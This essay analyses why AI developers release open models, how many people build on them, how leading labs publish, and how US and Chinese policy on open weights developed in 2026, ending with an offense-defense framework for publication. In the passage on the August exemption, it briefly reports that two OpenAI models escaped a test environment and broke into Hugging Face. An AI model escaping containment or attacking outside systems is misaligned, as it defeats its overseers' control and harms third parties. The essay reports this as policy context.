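Some companies spend heavily to train a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many purposes, and then let anyone download it. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, University of Florida economists Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to work out why. They collected data on 95 openly released models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba (Qwen), covering July 2023 to October 2025.

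Each model's openness score, from 0 to 1, was the average of six ratings, which covered its weights, licence, training data and design, and how easily outsiders could adapt and run it. Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.916, while DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.416. The measure of adoption was the number of developers who built on each model each month.

Jamison and Yu's economic model has two stages. The owner first decides how open to make an AI model, and outside developers then decide which model to build on. Openness lets rivals imitate the model and means customers no longer have to pay the owner for access. It also attracts developers, whose adaptations, bug reports and patterns of use can help the owner build a better successor. That successor then attracts more developers, in what Jamison and Yu call "a virtuous cycle".

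Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. The firms open their models anyway, so Jamison and Yu infer that the expected long-term benefits, mainly what the firms learn from outside developers, make up the difference.

That inference is weaker than it sounds, because nobody observed the costs or the long-term benefits. Jamison and Yu assumed that each firm chooses the degree of openness that benefits it most, assigned a starting value to each adopter, and looked for the costs that would best explain the firms' choices. They then estimated how much future value those choices implied. Using other starting values changed the estimates enormously, although the long-term part remained larger. A firm might also open a model to undercut a rival, to please its government, or because its staff believe in openness. The economic model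 doesn't account for these motives separately, so its estimate of future value could easily include them.

Jamison and Yu estimate more directly what owners gain from outsiders. Across 62 pairs of successive models, an extra hundred outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be a large gain, since the median quality score in the monthly data was 0.169. But the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it uses data from only five companies. A firm that is rapidly increasing its research budget would also tend to release popular models and then better ones, whatever it learned from outsiders. Jamison and Yu controlled for the size of the next model and for lasting differences between firms, which would remove only part of this problem.

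Jamison and Yu's most useful finding for Cascio's proposal is that openness increases adoption less as model quality rises, and appears to reduce it for the best models. The estimated effect of openness on adoption is 6.453 − 14.923*q*, where *q* is the model's quality. The effect is strongly positive at the median score, at about 3.9. It reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43 and is negative for the best model in the data, which scored 0.575. They suggest that strong models need expensive computers, so fewer outsiders can use the freedom to modify them.

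The incentive to open a model also seems to fade near the frontier. Jamison and Yu cite similar evidence from Habibi (2025), whose *Open Sourcing GPTs* argues that firms can more easily bear losing knowledge to rivals when a technology has many uses and they can specialise in particular applications. Cascio addressed his appeal to the leading developers, who on this evidence have the most to lose by opening a model and may attract the fewest extra participants. But the Florida data include no closed models, so they cannot show how many people would build on the strongest systems if their owners released them.

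### How many people build on open models?

Use of open models has grown quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Their cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later.

Downloads are a poor measure of participation. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files, including those from bots and from automated tests that fetch the same model repeatedly. The count can also be too low, since a company may download a model once and then run it for many customers.

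Derivatives are better evidence, because someone had to modify the original model to make each one. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026 that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models, traces how developers modify one another's modifications over many generations. One IBM model has 146 descendants.

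These changes take very different amounts of work. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) sorted downloads by how developers had made the model. Fine-tuned models, which are trained further on chosen examples, received 21% of downloads. Another 16% went to models given a longer second round of general training, and 4% to quantised models, which are compressed copies that run on cheaper machines. Compressing a model can be very useful to others, but it seldom adds to the understanding of AI.

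Most uploads also attract little interest. By August 2026 Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million models, according to theCUBE Research, and 85.6% of them had been downloaded fewer than 200 times. 1.5% of the models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that people typically stay engaged with an open model for about six weeks after its release. Many more people therefore try the field than produce work that others use.

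The smaller group has still grown. Hugging Face reports that developers with no company or university behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Robotics is perhaps the clearest case of outsiders adding something researchers need. The number of robotics datasets on the site rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, and interest in the company's free robotics software also grew fast. Hugging Face profits from activity on its site, and a count of datasets doesn't measure their quality, but people who record and share robot data are doing more than using a finished product.

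Openly released models therefore attract people, some of whom produce new work. What they can contribute depends on what the developer has opened. Landay calls releasing only the weights "open distribution", because outsiders still cannot study how the training data shaped the model's behaviour or reproduce the way its makers built it. While volunteers can repair an ordinary open-source program itself, Jamison and Yu point out that people who adapt an AI model usually leave the original unchanged, and that its owner may later use what they learned. The owner can then keep the improved version private, as companies did with improvements to the molecule viewer RasMol.

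### Do the leading laboratories still publish?

The leading laboratories publish a smaller share of their work than they once did. For about a decade, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, big technology companies recruited academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. The results flowed back to universities, in what Semafor, like Cascio, calls a virtuous cycle. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, top AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and sometimes to stop publishing papers.

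The history of the transformer helps explain the change. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that led to ChatGPT. Supporters of openness hope for this kind of reuse, but it also gave Google a serious competitor, and the commercial race that followed gave every leading firm a reason to publish less. The transformer's very large success made openness commercially riskier for the firms that had practised it, whereas Cascio expected early successes to encourage more openness.

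The share of AI papers with industry funding has declined moderately since 2020. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that it rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by 14%, which would leave it at roughly 9.5%. Other researchers cited these papers more during the decline, so the influence of the companies funding them grew.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds a similar decline in industry's share of papers at five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The papers that companies do publish have become better documented, and since 2018 they have included more of the details needed to repeat an experiment than academic papers have. But these may be the papers that companies lose least by publishing, and the researchers suggest that the code and data may no longer offer a competitive edge.

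Paper counts don't capture much of what firms now withhold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration for several of their largest systems. Firms still choose how much to disclose, and they differ widely. In Stanford's (2025) transparency index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Of the thirteen companies in the index, only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

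Paper counts also miss some disclosures. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. Alpöge announced it in a social media post rather than a paper. Mathematicians can use the result, but it does not help anyone build a model like Claude Fable 5.

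AI has kept growing, although in the simple model a field that starts to withhold its results should eventually shrink. The most likely reason is that recruitment no longer depends much on the leading laboratories' papers, since newcomers can start from a downloaded AI model, and high pay and public attention attract many others.

### Does publishing help with hiring?

The promise of publication evidently helped companies recruit academics before 2022, since they kept making it. There is less reason to think it matters much to recruitment now. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* describes a sharp rise in the number of AI researchers moving from universities to industry. It cites a 2025 analysis of data from nearly seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in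 the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

Bostrom expected able young people like these to care most about publishing, but many of them joined companies that were becoming more secretive. High salaries and access to the most advanced models may outweigh the loss of freedom to publish. Researchers who are already well known also have less need to prove their ability by publishing.

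Staff could probably get more openness if they wanted it enough. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, report that many leading laboratories began with scientific cultures that prized openness, and that a small group of elite researchers has "extraordinary influence" over company policy. Still, nobody seems to have compared laboratories that offer similar pay and computing power but different rights to publish. Without that comparison, the evidence supports only the conclusion that a leading company can now hire excellent researchers without letting them publish freely. A university or small company that cannot match the salaries may still need to offer that freedom.

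### Do newcomers work on safety or on capability?

More research is not obviously a benefit if most of it makes AI more powerful and little makes it safer. Opening a system lets outsiders do both kinds of work, so at first sight openness just speeds up both.

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect safety to gain more. First, developers can easily test whether a system has become more capable, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking can more easily distort their judgement of safety. Outsiders who do not share the developers' hopes may correct that judgement. Second, safety benefits everyone, while the profit from a more capable system goes mostly to its owner. Outsiders and their funders may therefore put a larger share of their effort into safety than the company would.

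He also gives reasons to doubt this. Volunteers may prefer to work on capability because it is more fun or shows off their skill better. Safety research may be harder to divide among many scattered people. It is also likely to be fairly open already, so a general increase in openness would speed it up less than it would speed up other research.

Newcomers could make an unusually careful group's project less safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people work on a system, half of them on safety. After they open the project, 180 others join, of whom 5% work on safety. The number of safety researchers rises from 10 to 19, but their share of the project falls from half to under a tenth. If the amount of safety work needed stays the same, the project is better off. But if every advance in capability creates new safety problems, the nine extra safety researchers may be far too few to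 keep up with the other 171 newcomers. Bostrom warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally careful whether or not they are. A company that wants to keep its work secret for commercial reasons also has a motive to accept this argument against openness.

The evidence on how careful newcomers are is not encouraging. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) collects earlier surveys of Hugging Face, including one of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed the training data and 18% gave any information about bias. Another survey, of 1.82 million models, found that 96% had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong. Poor documentation makes models harder for others to check, though it does not make them dangerous, and many of these uploads are experiments that hardly anyone uses.

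Open-source projects in general have trouble supervising so many newcomers. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes a growing gap between the number of participants and the number of maintainers who feel responsible for a project. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, expects the gap to keep widening as new developers join at record rates. It recommends a clear path from contributor to reviewer to maintainer, which would help a careful group teach newcomers its standards before giving them any control.

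Outsiders have not taken the lead in safety research either. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined work on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than the leading academic institutions did. But citations measure attention, and famous companies attract a lot of it. The companies can also study their own unreleased models, which outsiders usually cannot, so part of their lead may come from secrecy rather than from outsiders having little to offer.

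Outsiders can correct a company's optimism only if they can examine its systems and report what they find. Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A company may have a fair reason to remove a technical detail from a report, but if it can also remove an unwelcome conclusion, the public and other researchers lose the independent judgement that Bostrom hoped openness would bring.

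## Does openness give developers more influence over policy?

Cascio expected open research to attract people who would then gain "greater influence over policy". His virtuous cycle depends on that influence, since a government can restrict publication no matter how many people have joined in. He never explained where the influence would come from, but there are four plausible sources. People who build on open work may defend it when a government threatens it. Officials may rely on open developers for expertise. Lawmakers may copy what developers already do in public. Open research may also give governments better foresight, although they may not use it as the developers would like.

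The best test so far is a dispute in Washington in the summer of 2026. The US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, a large part of the technology industry protested, and officials then left open models out of a new system for reviewing advanced AI. Open developers got much of what they had asked for, but it is less clear that their openness was the reason.

### The June order

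President Donald Trump planned to sign an AI executive order on May 21, but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Trump signed a narrower version on June 2.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) creates a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. This is meant to give the people who protect hospitals, banks and power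 companies early access to powerful models. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence for publishing or releasing AI models, and it does not mention open weights.

The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days for its review. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. So technology companies had already won a shorter review before anyone argued about whether it should cover open models.

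### Kimi K3 and the open letter

That argument began in earnest on July 16, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular ranking for website coding. Moonshot published the weights on July 27.

Senior officials spent several weeks that summer debating what to do about Chinese open models. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to *New York Times* sources cited by The Decoder. The officials also discussed whether the Commerce Department should impose new rules. The administration had considered similar measures in 2025, when it looked at letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed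 the models' security and accepted liability for any breach (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

On July 24 a group of companies published an open letter against restricting open weights. The signatories argued that open models lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it. But they thought that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams would find flaws a single company might miss. Cascio made a very similar argument in 2002, also citing open-source software as a precedent.

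The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270, now including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel.

Anthropic had not, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless because those who launch cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

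But Amodei did think open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones. Developers have great difficulty adding safeguards to them or monitoring their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. He therefore wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The signatories had defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that some uses were unlawful.

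So by late July both sides opposed a ban, and the remaining dispute was over whether the government should test the most capable open models before release.

### The August exemption

On August 4 the White House showed its review framework to AI companies. It has not published the document, so outsiders know its contents only through people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It also includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption for open models.

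The exclusion of US open-weight models from the White House's AI testing framework may not last. Officials told companies at a meeting that they were considering adding open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). An open model might also face review if its capabilities jumped, according to a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

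### Did the protest cause the exemption?

The order of events fits Cascio's claim. Officials considered restrictions, companies that make or use open models objected, and within two weeks the officials had left those models unrestricted. Some of the objectors depended on open models for their business. Ollama and LM Studio make programs for running downloaded models on one's own computer, which would be of little use if every developer kept its weights private. Molecular nanotechnology never had companies like these, and its advocates had no customers supporting them when they went to Congress in 2003.

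Yet much of the letter's political weight came from companies with other interests. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, so they profit when more organisations run their own models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, and signing required little of them because the letter did not commit anyone to release anything.

Nvidia is the hardest case to classify, because it is also a leading American developer of open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary in the week before the framework meetings, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in those meetings. Huang may well have argued for open weights, but a small laboratory that had released the same models would probably not have got a meeting with the president.

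The events of May are a rough control case because open weights were not yet the issue. Technology leaders reportedly persuaded Trump to delay the order, and the signed version had a much shorter review. If the administration gives way to the industry on closed models too, the industry's access to the president explains much of its influence, and openness explains less.

Officials might have exempted open models even without pressure. A voluntary review depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek it. One lobbyist told Axios that the review was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The alarming incidents of the previous weeks had also involved closed models. OpenAI had just announced that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face's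 own analysts counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days.

The administration also seems to have favoured American open models already. Semafor reported that in July the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem", though another official would not rule out action over Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. That fear resembles Cascio's worry about monopoly. It could have come from open developers' arguments over many years, but such influence would be slower than a letter's and much harder to trace.

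An early draft of the framework would help show whether the letter caused the exemption for open models. If a draft from before July 24 already excluded them, the letter did not cause the exemption, though earlier lobbying might have. The protest more probably helped to stop the proposed sanctions and the cloud ban, since The Decoder describes the administration backing off after an outcry from Silicon Valley. But open developers were only one part of the alliance behind that outcry.

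### Whose expertise did officials use?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. But Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review, or what would happen if they did.

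The closed developers helped edit rules that apply to them, while most open developers learned afterwards that they were exempt. An exemption is valuable, but it does not give open developers a say in the policy, and the next version of the rules can remove it.

Secrecy may help a company become the expert that officials consult. If officials want to know what an unreleased model can do, they have to ask its owner for access, and the owner can negotiate. When the weights are public, officials can download the model and test it themselves, or ask a university to do it. The developer still knows more than anyone else about how it trained the model, but it has less bargaining power with officials.

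This may be better for the public, because officials can hear from experts who do not work for the company, and Cascio would surely have welcomed that. But openness can therefore increase the influence of outside researchers while reducing that of the developer who opened the work. Cascio's phrase "greater influence over policy" covers both groups, and a developer deciding whether to publish might care a great deal about which one gains influence.

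### When published safety practices become law

Publishing a practice can influence law even if the developer never meets with lawmakers. Lawmakers regulating a new technology need rules that companies can follow, and a practice that several companies already follow in public is an obvious candidate. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. California's law shows how a published practice can influence legislation.

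California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said SB 53 would formalize what it and other leading companies were already doing.

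The close resemblance does not show that the companies' example caused the law. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which also required developers to write and publish safety plans. Many AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a panel of experts for advice, and they recommended an approach based largely on transparency. The pressure to legislate therefore came from legislators and probably would have existed without the companies' documents.

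The published policies more plausibly affected what the law contained. They gave legislators a requirement that companies could hardly call impossible, since several were already meeting it. But basing a law on companies' own practices also limits what it can achieve, because companies tend to choose practices they can accept. SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their precautions and then follow them.

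California copied practices mainly from closed developers, which had published their safety plans but kept their code and weights private. This supports the narrower kind of openness that Bostrom favoured and suggests that a developer can influence regulation by publishing a fairly short document.

### Foresight and state control

Bostrom noted that better foresight could lead governments to take AI out of developers' control. Openness about capabilities shows a government what AI can do and perhaps what it will soon be able to do. This helps officials prepare, but they may also decide that the technology is too important to leave in private hands, so this kind of openness makes a state takeover more likely. Openness about code makes a takeover harder, because a government cannot easily monopolise something that everyone already has.

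In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Lawfare notes that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, only to chips.

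Critics blamed Anthropic's candour. A *Financial Times* analysis, carried in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that five in every thousand words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI.

A word count can't show what persuaded the officials. They worried that foreign military intelligence might misuse the models, and they could have reached that view from their own assessments. Openness about capabilities would also mainly involve publishing test results, which are more informative than general warnings about risk. The order was far from nationalisation, since Anthropic kept its models and the government later lifted the controls on Fable once new safeguards were in place. Still, a government took control of who could use a private company's product because of its capabilities,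 which is a small step in the direction Bostrom described.

The other half of the argument has better support. The day after the ban, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a licence that lets anyone download it, and advertised it as free from borders. A single order had made Anthropic's models unavailable worldwide, but nobody could do the same to GLM-5.2 once people had copies. American law has little power over weights that are already public.

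This gives open developers some protection from governments, but the protection doesn't depend on anyone in government listening to them. It also gives a government that wants control a reason to act before the release.

### Does it work in China?

Chinese companies have had more success with open weights than anyone else. Downloads of their open models passed those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. If early successes give developers influence over policy, these companies should have a lot of it in Beijing.

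The Chinese government does support open models. On July 17, 2026, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. But Cheung and Wang explain this support mostly by the state's own interests. China gains from letting developers everywhere improve its models because it is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had 5% as much as the United States. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to a leading model. The government and armed forces can run such a model offline, on classified data, without relying on a supplier who might cut them off.

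China also hopes for influence abroad. The law professor Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, argues that countries adopting Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. If he is right, openness would give Beijing, rather than the developers, influence over other countries' policies.

The companies have their own reasons for releasing weights. A product director at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, said that a Chinese firm has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there would not trust its online service. Since the companies and the state both want open weights but for different reasons, the government's support is poor evidence that the companies influenced its policy.

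The case in which their interests diverged is more informative. In the month before July 8, Commerce Ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times reports that the officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence. In May, at a meeting organised by the Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open technology, but would have to submit frontier technology to a security assessment and, in principle, not release the most sensitive technology at all.

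On October 16 China's Commerce and Science Ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) notes that the strongest general models are among the targets. The draft restricts openness less than the summer's meetings had suggested. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the ministry explained that a company releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence. Technology already made public through open source or academic papers would be outside the controls. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app.

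The ministry also said it had listened to the main companies before drafting the rules, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The easy terms for open source may therefore reflect some lobbying. But this is the ministry's own account, and a government that wanted its open models to spread would have offered much the same terms without it.

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public had until November 15 to comment. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Both could still release models, but they now had to tell the state first.

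In Cascio's cycle, success leads to more openness, but in China it seems to have made the models valuable enough for the state to want a say in their release. The weakest models could always have been released freely. Officials became interested in restrictions as Chinese models approached the American frontier, and some scholars want a complete ban on releasing weights that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. An automatic licence is a light burden, but once a government has a licensing system, it can make licences harder to get.

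### Is the public safer for it?

Open developers' influence supports Cascio's argument only if they use it to promote policies that protect people. It is doubtful that the American exemption for open models does so, because the government now reviews closed models, whose owners can add safeguards or switch them off after release, but not open models, which nobody can recall. Fortune observes that the exemption also seems to cover Chinese models, which worry Washington most.

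The main loss is time. Officials don't need permission to test an open model after its release, so they can still learn what it does. But under the June order, defenders may get a covered model weeks before the public does, and can look for weaknesses in their own systems. If a developer publishes the weights without giving defenders early access, attackers get them on the same day as defenders.

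The exemption has a reasonable defence. Because the review is voluntary, extending it to open models would have covered Moonshot or Alibaba only if they chose to take part. It might also have burdened small American developers, who would struggle to keep a model as secure as the framework requires, while their Chinese rivals avoided that burden. Even so, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the exemption itself could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

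Both sides have commercial motives, but these do not settle who is right. The signatories include companies that profit from cheap and plentiful models. Anthropic sells closed models, and the tests Amodei wants would apply to its open competitors too. His proposal would also need other governments to cooperate, as he acknowledged, because a developer abroad could ignore an American requirement and publish its weights.

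The framework is also a strange victory for openness because it is secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Another policy analyst, Sam Hammond, filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. Cascio wanted the public to be able to read and judge the plans for powerful technologies. Here people can download the AI models but cannot read the rules that exempt them, so they have no good way to judge whether the exemption was wise.

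The letter's signatories and Amodei disagreed most sharply about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more, especially in biology, and wanted each capable model tested before release to find out. Under the August framework, the government has no arrangement to test open models before release, although a wrong answer would be hardest to correct for those models.

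## When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

The misuse objection to open research is that a published method reaches terrorists as well as vaccine researchers. Amodei and the signatories of the open-weights letter had much the same argument as Joy and Cascio did in 2000.

Cascio drew a comparison with computer viruses, arguing that public ignorance of how software works does not stop them. It mainly helps the few people who do understand software, and companies that would rather not admit their products have flaws. He expected the same of biology. When a terrorist misused it, "a swarm of people around the world looking for defenses" would protect the public faster than officials worried about blame would.

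Defenders surely outnumber attackers, but their numbers help only if a repair exists and people can install it before the damage is done. Cascio's example comes from the field where repairs are easiest to make and to install in time.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when security researchers often wait about one month.

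Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that AI researchers were taking too many ideas about disclosure from computer security. They set out a framework for judging whether a piece of knowledge will help attackers or defenders more.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, which they call "counterfactual possession". Publication adds little harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge independently or learned it from other attackers. This is Cascio's position. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. An intelligence agency may be able to reproduce a piece of AI research that most fraudsters could not, and publishing it would still help the fraudsters.

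They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If all researchers reason this way, they all publish. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for a profession choosing its norms. It is harder for a company to follow when a foreign rival will release a similar model next month regardless, because withholding its own would delay such a model's release by a month at most.

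To use published research, attackers also have to find it, understand it and have whatever else it requires. A publication may contain everything they need, or only a small part, leaving them to do a great deal of work and obtain expensive equipment. Defensive research can help attackers too. For instance, the published design of a detector may show them how to avoid it.

Defenders, too, gain little from a warning about a danger they already knew about, but a lot from one that reveals a single hidden weakness among thousands. In that case, publication may bring in more people to look for a solution, which is the benefit Cascio emphasised.

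Publication helps defenders only if an effective solution is possible. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are fundamental to how a system works, and some attacks can overwhelm any defence. The solution also has to reach everyone at risk. The owner of a website can repair it for all its users at once, while a better lock protects only the people who buy and install it.

Shevlane and Dafoe deal mainly with deliberate misuse. They leave out arms races and the ordinary benefits of science, so a developer could reasonably publish something that is a loss for security under their framework.

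### Who gains most from a publication?

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone."

The size of the zone depends on what a developer releases. Publishing an idea that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had helps everyone else who is able to apply it. Releasing a finished program that anyone can run also helps people with hardly any skill. In AI, a new idea matters most to strong researchers, code to weaker ones, and weights to people who could not afford to train the model. Cascio's "few minor sociopaths" would gain little from a theoretical paper and much more from a working system.

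### A worked example

A simple measure of exposure is the number of capable attackers multiplied by the number of days until a defence is in place. Suppose two attackers already know about a weakness and publication raises that number to ten. Publication may or may not help defenders find a solution sooner.

| Policy | Capable attackers | Days until a defence is in place | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
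| Secrecy | 2 | 300 | 600 |
| Publication with a fast fix | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Publication with no faster fix | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |

Publication reduces exposure only if it shortens the wait for a defence by a larger factor than it multiplies the number of attackers. In this example, it creates five times as many attackers, so the defence has to arrive in under 60 days instead of the 300 it would take without publication. A fast fix would halve the exposure, but if publication doesn't speed up the defence, exposure is five times as large. If no defence is possible, there is no wait to shorten, and publication can only make things worse.

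Warning the defenders privately would be better still if they could work as fast as the crowd, since two attackers over 30 days would mean an exposure of only 60 attacker-days. This is why security researchers usually warn a software maker before publishing. Cascio would doubt that a few insiders could work that fast, and for some problems he would be right.

Exposure counts every attacker and every day equally, which suits a flaw in a website better than an engineered virus. With a self-replicating weapon, what matters most is whether anybody attacks at all. Suppose each attacker has a one in a thousand chance of striking on any given day. The chance of at least one attack is then about 45% under secrecy, 26% if publication leads to a fast fix and 95% if publication doesn't speed up the fix. Joy could cite the 95% figure against publication, but secrecy without a defence is also dangerous,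 with a 45% chance of attack.

### Why software is a poor guide

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, since software has a constant supply of flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe show that publication can have very different effects in other fields.

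Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Flaws in locks are hard to fix because the owner of each building has to pay for the repair. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices, hotels and apartment buildings use. There was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the systems. The researcher had followed the customs of computer security, but locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

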